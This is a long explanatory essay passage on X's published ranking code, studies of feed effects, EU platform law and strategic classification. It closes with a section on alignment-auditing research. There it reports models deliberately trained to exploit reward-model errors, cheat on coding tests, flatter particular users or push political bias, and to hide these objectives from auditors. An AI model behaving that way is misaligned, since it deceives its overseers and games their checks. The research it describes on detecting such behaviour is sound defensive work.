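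The weights apply to predictions of what one viewer will do, and the formula doesn't count the likes a post has already received. Many readers took the weights for exchange rates between past actions. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equates a reply with 27 retweets. The weight on a reply is actually 13.5 times the weight on a retweet and 27 times the weight on a like.

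Experts also disagreed about which actions were on the list. Narayanan thought the formula ignored passive behaviour such as pausing on a post, and welcomed this because people pause on trashy posts they would never share. But *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) lists lingering on a post for at least two minutes among the ten predicted actions.

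### The 2026 releases

In January 2026, X published a different system. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a copy of the repository, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a model finds elsewhere on X. It ranks both with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which X adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. The ranker is called Phoenix, and the same model family also finds the posts from elsewhere, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

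X says in the repository that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", which helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes as the main news. Phoenix instead relies on the viewer's recent actions and on numbers it has learned about her. This makes feature attribution less useful, much as the scrambled codes do in Ant International's fraud model. An attribution method can point to a past action, such as a reply the viewer wrote yesterday, or to a learned number that nobody has named.

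X kept the weighted sum. A May update added code for placing advertisements and for using more information about the viewer, such as the topics she follows, according to *x algorithm*, another copy of the repository. X published the current weights only on 13 August 2026, together with many of its filtering rules. This made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to let frequent posters download a list of any labels it had put on their account or posts.

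*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted trace of the August code, gives the details. Phoenix makes about sixty predictions per post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5, copying the link has 20, and a report has −234. Predicted viewing time now counts directly, adding 0.004 per second. If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises to 20. A 6% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.3 to a stranger's post and 1.2 to a friend's.

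Several rules then change a post's score. X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another step separates posts that are too similar. X selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35, because visibility rules remove some after ranking.

Reading the code is enough to explain these rules exactly. For example, an author may wonder why her replies reach fewer of her followers than her original posts do. She can get a more precise answer from the code than from any experiment: X applies the 0.75 discount to replies even when the viewer follows her.

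### What the code leaves unknown

The weights are readable, but the probabilities come from a trained model. Depending on the training data, the same code could produce a model that predicts a viewer will reply to recipes or to insults. Narayanan argues that the data matter much more than the code. Two models trained on the same data with different methods usually behave more alike than two trained with the same method on different data. Twitter withheld its models and data in 2023 on privacy grounds. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules, because it feared people would game the system.

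X's head of product told TechCrunch in August that people could run the ranker outside the company. But according to *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, X withheld Phoenix's live parameters and the way it builds each user's history of actions. The model in the May release was smaller than the one X uses, according to helloai. Outsiders can therefore check how the software works, but can't reproduce the ranking a particular person saw. They also can't confirm from the repository alone that X's servers run the published code and weights.

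These gaps matter most when assessing political bias. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on reactions will learn to promote populist and right-wing accounts because they provoke more reactions, so Elon Musk, X's owner, doesn't need programmers to write a right-wing slant into the code. This is plausible, but the code would look the same if the model had learned to favour the left, so you have to look at users' feeds to find out which it favours.

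### Comparing two feeds for the same person

Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. They recruited 806 US users and recorded the first ten posts in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The participants rated these posts in a random order. They judged the emotions in each post and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged the ideological leaning and whether the author was hostile to the other side.

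The table gives some of the differences, in standard deviations of the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after the post | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 |
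| Reader wants posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

The ranker was slightly better than the chronological feed at choosing posts people wanted, but worse at choosing political posts. Since participants rated posts from both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. However, the algorithmic feed included posts from strangers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra anger came from adding those posts and how much from reordering the rest.

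Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side. The share of posts attacking the other side hardly changed. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, so a platform might do better. Still, a feed people ask for may not be less one-sided.

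The study measured reactions to single posts, moments after people had read them. It couldn't show whether weeks of such posts change anyone's politics.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid US users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76% had the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

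| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Share priorities typical of Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in opinions seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

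Browser extensions recorded the posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people keep following the accounts they discovered through it. Participants who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. This may also explain why giving Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in a 2020 study did not change their political attitudes, since they had already used algorithmic feeds for years.

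The main weakness is that the two columns cover different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these traits didn't remove the contrast, but these users may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The main effect is better supported than the explanation for the asymmetry, because the team assigned the feeds at random within each group.

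The experiment is the best evidence on whether the 2023 feed changed opinions, but it can't show which part of the ranker was responsible. X could have changed its code during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing. Phoenix has since replaced the ranker they tested, so a regulator who wants to know whether today's feed changes opinions would need a new experiment.

### Using the code to explain the results

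Some researchers use the published weights to work out why the feed looks as it does. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, then compared these with the values the users said they held. They looked only at posts from accounts the users followed, which avoids the problem of strangers' posts in Milli and colleagues' comparison.

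People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means exact opposition. Their correlation with the values X promoted among these posts was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think the heavy weight on replies may be the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values, so the ranker may have learned to show them more such posts. The evidence is thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the team recorded from 149 people were replies. The explanation fits the published weights, but confirming it would require an experiment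 that changes the reply weight.

Li and Gao changed the weights in a simulation. They rebuilt the 2023 system, trained their own ranker on posts about the 2024 US election, and let simulated users spread the posts. Among real posts with equal total engagement, those linking to unreliable sources got a smaller share of replies. Replies were 33% of their combined replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46% for posts linking to reliable sources. A weighted sum helps posts linking to unreliable sources because many predicted likes and retweets can make up for few predicted replies.

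Changing the weights seldom solved this. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74% widened the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable posts, and the weights X published in August 2026 left it about the same. It worked better to lower a post's whole score unless the ranker predicted enough replies and quotes. At moderate settings, this rule cut unreliable posts' share of exposure by 5% to 8%.

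This simulation can show what would happen if X changed one part of the formula, which neither the code nor the experiments can. But the results depend on simulated users and a ranker that isn't X's. Li and Gao also count replies as thoughtful responses, while Epstein and colleagues suspect that many are confrontations. If so, a rule that requires more replies could reduce misinformation but also fill the feed with arguments.

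Researchers with access to Phoenix's trained parameters could study this more directly. They could use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to look for a component of the network's activations that predicts angry replies. X could then weaken that component for randomly chosen users and measure whether they saw fewer hostile posts and liked their feeds better. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that this experiment would be needed even if the component had a convincing name.

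The method would also have to work better than simpler ones. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. The reordering changed how those users felt about the other party, and the experiment required no access to the ranker's internals. Reading the internals would be more useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for in the posts.

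### What EU law requires platforms to reveal

For these studies, researchers had to recruit volunteers and collect their feeds through browser extensions. The DSA lets regulators and some researchers examine the largest platforms, including X, more closely.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess at least once a year whether they create systemic risks, for example to elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable measures, which can include changing the ranker.

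Article 37 requires the platform to pay an independent firm for a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the platform must say within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. A platform can get a positive opinion on its risk assessment for studying a risk properly, even if its feed still makes people angrier.

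Article 40 lets researchers who study systemic risks in the EU request data that are already public on the platform, such as a post's view count. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, although the platform may ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security. Such data could remove a major weakness of the studies of X. Gauthier and colleagues had feeds from only 599 people at the end of their experiment, while X has records for all its users.

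Article 72 allows the European Commission to order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. The Commission could use this power to obtain what X's repository lacks, including the trained parameters, and to compare the published code with the code X runs. But X would be explaining its algorithms while under investigation, and it has the same reasons as a lender to choose a convenient explanation. The Commission would do better to use its access to run its own tests.

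### Decisions on X, TikTok and Meta

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X misled users by selling blue checkmarks without meaningfully verifying who was behind the accounts, left important information out of its public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these violations concerns how X ranks posts, though obstructing researchers makes the ranking harder to study. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to fix the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It had extended a separate investigation that January to cover X's move to the Grok-based ranker.

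The Commission has also accepted commitments from Meta on tools for reporting posts and appealing against decisions (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Officials can check such tools, like X's checkmarks and advertising archive, by using the sites, but proving that a ranker causes harm is more difficult.

The Commission is attempting this with TikTok. On 6 February 2026, it issued preliminary findings that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA, partly because endless new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok could have to change the design or pay up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called the findings false and meritless. In July, the Commission found fault with similar features of Instagram and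 Facebook, including their personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

The European Commission's second set of preliminary findings against TikTok, in November 2026, concerned the ranker more directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects to the recommender system's "rabbit hole effect". It wants TikTok to change the feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

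TikTok could reply that people who watch many videos about dieting simply want more of them. The objection is reasonable. Researchers once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading people to extreme channels, but Milli and colleagues note that later studies found many viewers arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. The Commission could answer the objection by comparing what similar users see with and without personalization. It would need the feeds to establish that there is a difference, and reading TikTok's code could then help explain it.

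## When people change their behaviour to suit the model: a field experiment in Kenya

Twitter withheld much of its code in 2023, and the Dutch state hid the warning signs in SyRI, both because people who understand a model can game it. Researchers can measure the damage this does by publishing a rule, paying people according to it, and seeing how much worse its predictions become. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. They also tested a rule designed to keep working after people had read it. The idea for such rules comes from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory that treats a decision as a game.

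### The decider moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the game its standard form. One player, such as a lender, announces a rule for accepting and refusing applicants. The applicants then decide whether to change their features, which takes money or effort. An applicant does so if acceptance is worth more to her than the least money or effort needed to secure it. The lender wants to judge applicants as they were before any changes, so it has to anticipate their response when choosing the rule.

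Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, and only those at 10 or above will repay. Acceptance is worth 2 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs the applicant 1 and doesn't make them more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to two points to be accepted, assuming that those who would only break even still do so.

If applicants can raise their scores by at most two points, a threshold of 10 admits everyone who starts at 8 or above. If only those who start at 10 or above are qualified, the lender can set the threshold at 12 and admit all the qualified applicants and no one else. But qualified people who start below 12 then have to raise their scores to get an approval they already deserved.

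| Threshold | Who gets in | Unqualified people accepted, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and above | 10% | 0 |
| 11 | 9 and above | 5% | 0.05 |
| 12 | 10 and above | 0% | 0.20 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden:

$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

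Here *f* is the rule, *x* is an applicant's true features, *x'* is any set of features that the rule accepts, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* to *x'*. The formula averages the lowest cost of being accepted over all qualified applicants (*y* = 1). Milli, Miller and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one the lender would have used had nobody responded must increase the social burden.

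In the example, raising the threshold from 11 to 12 prevents as many mistakes as raising it from 10 to 11, but adds three times as much to the burden. A lender that cared about its applicants might stop at 11. Applicants as a group spend the same amount at all three thresholds, but raising the threshold shifts that spending from unqualified applicants, who pay to be approved at 10, to qualified ones.

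The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each point costs 2 for applicants who have less time or money. Their burden is 0.10 at a threshold of 11 and 0.40 at 12, and the gap between their burden and that of other applicants grows from 0.05 to 0.20. At 12, gaining the points is no longer worthwhile for those with true scores between 10 and 11, so the lender refuses them although they would have repaid. Milli, Miller and colleagues show that this widening is a general pattern under two definitions of disadvantage.

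The best threshold is easy to find with one score but can be very hard to find with many features. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, but also showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast general method can find even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small adjustment improves, unless two classes of problems, P and PLS, are the same. Most computer scientists expect them to differ. These results concern the worst case, and a lender may be satisfied with a good approximation.

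### The app and its weekly challenges

Many lenders in Kenya score people by how they use their phones. At the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender. Gaming of these scores was already a problem. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one fraudster spent several months working out a lender's approval pattern and then took $30,000 in a day.

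Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid rewards instead. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, apps and battery levels. Each week, participants could accept a new "challenge" and receive the reward money by phone.

The training data came from the first 19 weeks. In control weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour for a given reward, the easier the change must have been for them.

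People could change their texts more easily than their calls, and outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones. A reward of one cent changed the number of texts sent 49 times as much as the number of people called during working hours, although the estimate for texts was imprecise. Changing behaviour was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. Estimates like these quantify the distinction between features that people can easily change and features they can't, which also matters for secrecy in welfare investigations.

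In the last eight weeks, the app paid people for resembling a certain type of person. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from a participant's phone use that she was a high earner. Others targeted intelligence, marital status, technical skill and several measures of social and phone activity. The researchers randomly varied two things:

- **The rule.** The app calculated payments with either a standard rule or one that allowed for gaming.
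- **The information.** Some participants learned only the target and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula, in words, and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour.

### How the robust rule works

The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum of features and drops the weaker ones. It assumes that people will carry on as before. The robust rule starts from a simple model of how they respond. If the rule pays *β* cents for each extra unit of a behaviour, and a change of *Δ* units costs a person ½*cΔ*², she gains most by choosing *Δ* = *β*/*c*. The researchers then chose the payments that would be most accurate after everyone had made such changes:

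$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta'(x+C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula, *y* is the payment a person should receive, *α* is a base payment, *x* is their natural behaviour and *C* contains the costs of changing each behaviour. The term *C*⁻¹*β* is the change in behaviour that the rule causes. Without this term, the formula would be an ordinary regression.

The two rules for high earners illustrate the difference. The changes in the table are *β*/*c* for a typical participant:

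| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Standard rule pays | Expected change | Robust rule pays | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395¢ | −11.3 | −0.107¢ | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065¢ | +1.8 | – | – |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | – | – | −0.121¢ | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625¢ | +1.3 | +0.542¢ | +1.1 |

High earners in the sample sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducts money for each text, but people can easily send fewer. This does harm when some people cut back more than others, because a skilled gamer with an average income can then look richer than a high earner who hasn't changed their behaviour. If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could simply lower the base payment to match. Because people differ, the robust rule puts less weight on texts, while the payment for calls hardly changes.

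### What disclosure did to accuracy

Björkegren and colleagues measured how far the payments were from what each person should have received. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all the targeted traits:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw only the target | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants also saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule left the error 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard rule, which removed 59% of the increase. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported a remaining increase of about 8%. The 9.3% figure applies to a company that uses a secret standard rule and is considering publishing a robust one. For a company that already had a robust rule, disclosure would have raised the error from $3.71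 to $4.13, or about 11%.

The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant across all traits (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be chance because each figure comes from fewer than 100 weekly results.

When participants saw only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, compared with 26% when they saw the formula. In the income challenge with the formula hidden, people seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, which lowered their pay, though this estimate is imprecise.

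The 23% may be higher than it would be for a typical trait. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that they chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, which favours traits that are sensitive to gaming. The predictions were also weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so for those traits even an ungamed rule was barely better than paying everyone the average. A lender with a more predictive model has more accuracy to lose from gaming, but the model could lose some and still be useful.

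Real borrowers might respond more or less strongly than the participants did. The payments were about as large as typical phone-based loans in Kenya, but a $5 prize is more attractive than a $5 loan because nobody has to pay it back. Participants also saw the exact payment for each of at most three behaviours, which is far more than American applicants learn from a refusal letter. But they had less than a week to respond to each challenge, while borrowers can spend months learning what works.

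Companies often deal with gaming by retraining the model on the new behaviour. In a simulation chosen to show how this can fail, Björkegren and colleagues found that retraining alternated indefinitely between two bad rules, because each new rule fitted people's response to the previous one. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Another common approach is to leave out every feature that people can easily change, but this discards useful information.

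### What secrecy costs both sides

Hiding the rule worked in Kenya, at least for the researchers' accuracy, but it can backfire when people know a little about the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues show this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021). They consider a lender that chooses its rule as if applicants knew it, then keeps it secret. The applicants try to infer the rule from the lender's decisions about people they know.

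In the earlier example, suppose the lender's secret threshold is 12 and applicants believe it is 11.9. Qualified people between 10 and 11.9 buy just enough points to reach 11.9, and those between 11.9 and 12 buy none because they think they are safe. The lender refuses both groups, a fifth of all qualified applicants, because they guessed 0.1 too low. If applicants had guessed 12.1, the lender would have refused only those between 10 and 10.1, and some of the others would have bought slightly more points than they needed.

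Ghalme and colleagues call the lender's extra error the price of opacity. It is the error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. In the example, the error rate rises from 0% to 10% of all applicants. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive whenever the share of people whose outcome changes because of secrecy is more than twice the error rate under disclosure.

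They also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, using six features that borrowers could change, such as card utilization and loan size. Each simulated applicant learned about the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, the lender's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than when it disclosed the rule. With 4,096 examples, far more than any real applicant would see, accuracy was still about 4 points lower.

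The applicants could lose more than the lender. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender refused about half of the qualified people it would have accepted if it had disclosed its model. Ghalme and colleagues also used the real social connections between Prosper's users to determine whose results each applicant could learn from. One woman would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged, but the lender had refused almost everyone she knew, so she changed it and was refused too. Secrecy therefore favours well-connected people, who have more results to learn from.

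The study uses a model to simulate applicants' responses, and it judges which decisions are correct by Prosper's own risk ratings, not by repayment. The lender is also badly prepared, because it raises its threshold to counter precise gaming and then prevents applicants from gaming precisely. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative and that a lender who knew what applicants believed could correct for it.

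In Kenya, neither rule did worse when it was hidden, probably because participants knew so little about the rules that their changes followed no consistent pattern that could mislead the app. Secrecy seems to protect a model best when people know little about it, and they usually learn more over time. Credit advice is widely available online, and a German campaign collected people's SCHUFA data to reconstruct the score. The experiment can't show how long secrecy would have lasted, because it was too short and the researchers kept changing the target.

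*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, a theoretical paper in the journal Management Science, finds that a firm gains from publishing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, and that under some conditions the algorithm also predicts better. Users don't always gain. Björkegren and colleagues describe one way gaming can improve predictions. If the people a lender wants to accept find it easier than others to change a behaviour, the change itself is a sign of a good applicant.

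### Gaming and real improvement

In the threshold example, buying points never made anyone more likely to repay, but many real changes do. A borrower who pays off debt raises her score and also becomes a safer customer, which a lender should welcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the decision, from improvement, which also changes the outcome the model is meant to predict.

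A feature can predict an outcome well even if changing it wouldn't improve that outcome. High earners in the Kenyan experiment made more calls, but making more calls doesn't raise a person's income. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that anyone who successfully designs a rule to encourage improvement must have worked out, explicitly or not, which features cause the outcome. Attribution methods don't identify these causes. A Shapley value, for example, describes how a feature affects the score, not the borrower's ability to repay.

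Choosing a causal feature may still not be enough if people can change it in more than one way. Suppose a woman owes $1,760 on a card with a $2,000 limit, so her utilization is 88%, and a lender rewards utilization below 45%. She could pay off $870, or she could ask the bank to double her limit, which would lower her utilization to 44% without reducing her debt.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can steer people towards the intended kind of effort. If asking for a higher credit limit takes a borrower less effort than repaying and lowers her utilization at least as much, no reward for low utilization, however large, will persuade her to repay. The lender has to measure something else too, such as the balance in dollars. Repaying improves both features and a higher limit improves only utilization, so the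 lender can choose weights that make repayment the better use of her effort.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) starts from a pessimistic version of this result. When gaming is easier than honest effort, a single decision can't encourage improvement without outside help such as subsidies. The paper instead studies a series of levels through which people can rise or fall. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who, like most borrowers, don't fully know the rule or which features affect which others.

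Miller, Milli and Hardt point out that the line between gaming and improvement is also partly moral. A lender might call it gaming when a reliable borrower opens a card only to build a credit history, but the borrower could reply that she is correcting the model's underestimate of her reliability.

### Why recourse and gaming can use the same disclosure

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat recourse as a search for the cheapest action within the applicant's control that would get her accepted:

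$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=1$$

Here *a* is a change to the applicant's features *x*, and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes available to her. This set might include lowering her card balance but not lowering her age. If the search finds no successful change, she has no recourse.

The applicant makes the same calculation in the game of Hardt and colleagues. Milli, Miller and colleagues average its result, the minimum cost of a successful change, to get the social burden. In one theory the applicant is someone to help and in the other someone to guard against, but the mathematics is the same. The difference is whether the change *a* affects repayment, and the lender's model contains no information about that.

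If the lender tells the refused car loan applicant that she would have been approved with a utilization of 45%, she could therefore either pay down her cards or get higher limits. The CJEU's suggestion that a company explain how far different data would have changed the result allows for this kind of statement. A lender that wants to encourage repayment could tell her how much debt to repay instead of giving her a target percentage, but this would be honest only if it then approved people who repaid that amount.

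She could also use an explanation to correct a record that lists a stranger's debt as hers, which neither theory covers well. Strategic classification usually assumes that the original data are true and that changes make them less informative, but here the original data are false and the change makes them more informative. Fear of gaming may be a fair reason to hide the model's exact weights, but it is a poor reason to hide from people what a lender has recorded about them.

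### Credit, feeds and fraud

In credit, how much a lender should disclose depends on the feature. Telling people that missed payments count against them does little harm, because they can only avoid missed payments by paying on time. Features that only correlate with repayment, such as the number of texts someone sends, are a worse basis for both the model and the explanation. A robust rule gives them less weight, so the lender also has fewer odd reasons to explain. Where applicants might lie, for example about their income, the lender can check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of such an audit as the lever that the theory has neglected.

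Secrecy probably protects a feed ranker less than a credit model. A borrower sees only a few credit decisions in her life, while someone who posts every day can compare the view counts of hundreds of posts. People who make a living from posting would learn much of what works on X even if the company had never published its weights. Milli, Miller and colleagues give the number of likes on a page as an example of a feature that predicts quality but is easy to game, and say a robust ranker would give it little weight. The problem that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe applies to replies. If provoking people takes less effort than writing something worth discussing, and earns at least as many replies, then giving replies more weight won't produce better discussions.

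Fraud is the hardest case for disclosure, because a thief with a stolen card has no honest way to improve the payment, and any change the thief makes is gaming. An honest customer whose payment the bank has blocked does need a way forward, but it doesn't have to involve the model's features. The bank can offer her a step that is easy for her but hard for a thief, such as confirming the payment in her banking app. This gives her recourse without explaining why the model flagged the payment. It works only if the bank offers a step like this to everyone it blocks, including customers who don't have a smartphone.

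## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

A credit model predicts repayment, and a bank can check its predictions once the loans are two years old. A general-purpose language model has no single outcome to check it against. Its developers train it to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and it may learn something they didn't intend, such as how to get a high rating for a bad answer. Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour of this kind, by an auditor who doesn't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find.

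Auditing methods are hard to judge because when an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the method may be weak. Researchers therefore hold auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known auditing game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on texts that described such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. According to one text, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

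The model also exploited errors it had only read about and that training had never rewarded. This is evidence that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models supposedly like, and not just a list of habits. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams that knew nothing about the model's hidden objective investigated it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

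The game showed that an audit can succeed, but it is weak evidence that interpretability is useful. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data. The data included descriptions of the errors the model exploited, so a team could find most of the answer by searching for the right words. Only four teams took part, which is too few to tell how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

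People can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

### 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used such an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models, each a copy of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 that had been given one of 14 behaviours. One is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the known tests.

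To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models then readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder form of this training gave the model evasive replies to imitate, and a stronger form also penalized replies that revealed the behaviour.

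The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this process 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 investigations per tool.

The investigator could always chat with the model in the ordinary way, so the comparison isolates what each tool adds, much as the score-only condition did for the fraud analysts. The table gives some of the overall results:

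| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text with no chat format | about 35% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | about 35% |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's reply | about 35% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
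| User sampling with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the activations meant to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

Automatic prompt generation made text completion, user sampling and prefilling effective. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, so the investigator no longer had to produce good inputs itself.

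The 58% figure needs some caution because it averages over models that learned the behaviour in different ways. Text completion with generated prompts identified the behaviour in about 85% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents, but in only about 31% when the model had learned it from conversations (the 31% is calculated from the averages). A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when given raw text to continue, so the tool partly recovers the training material. If a model had picked up an objective by accident, there might be no such documents to recover.

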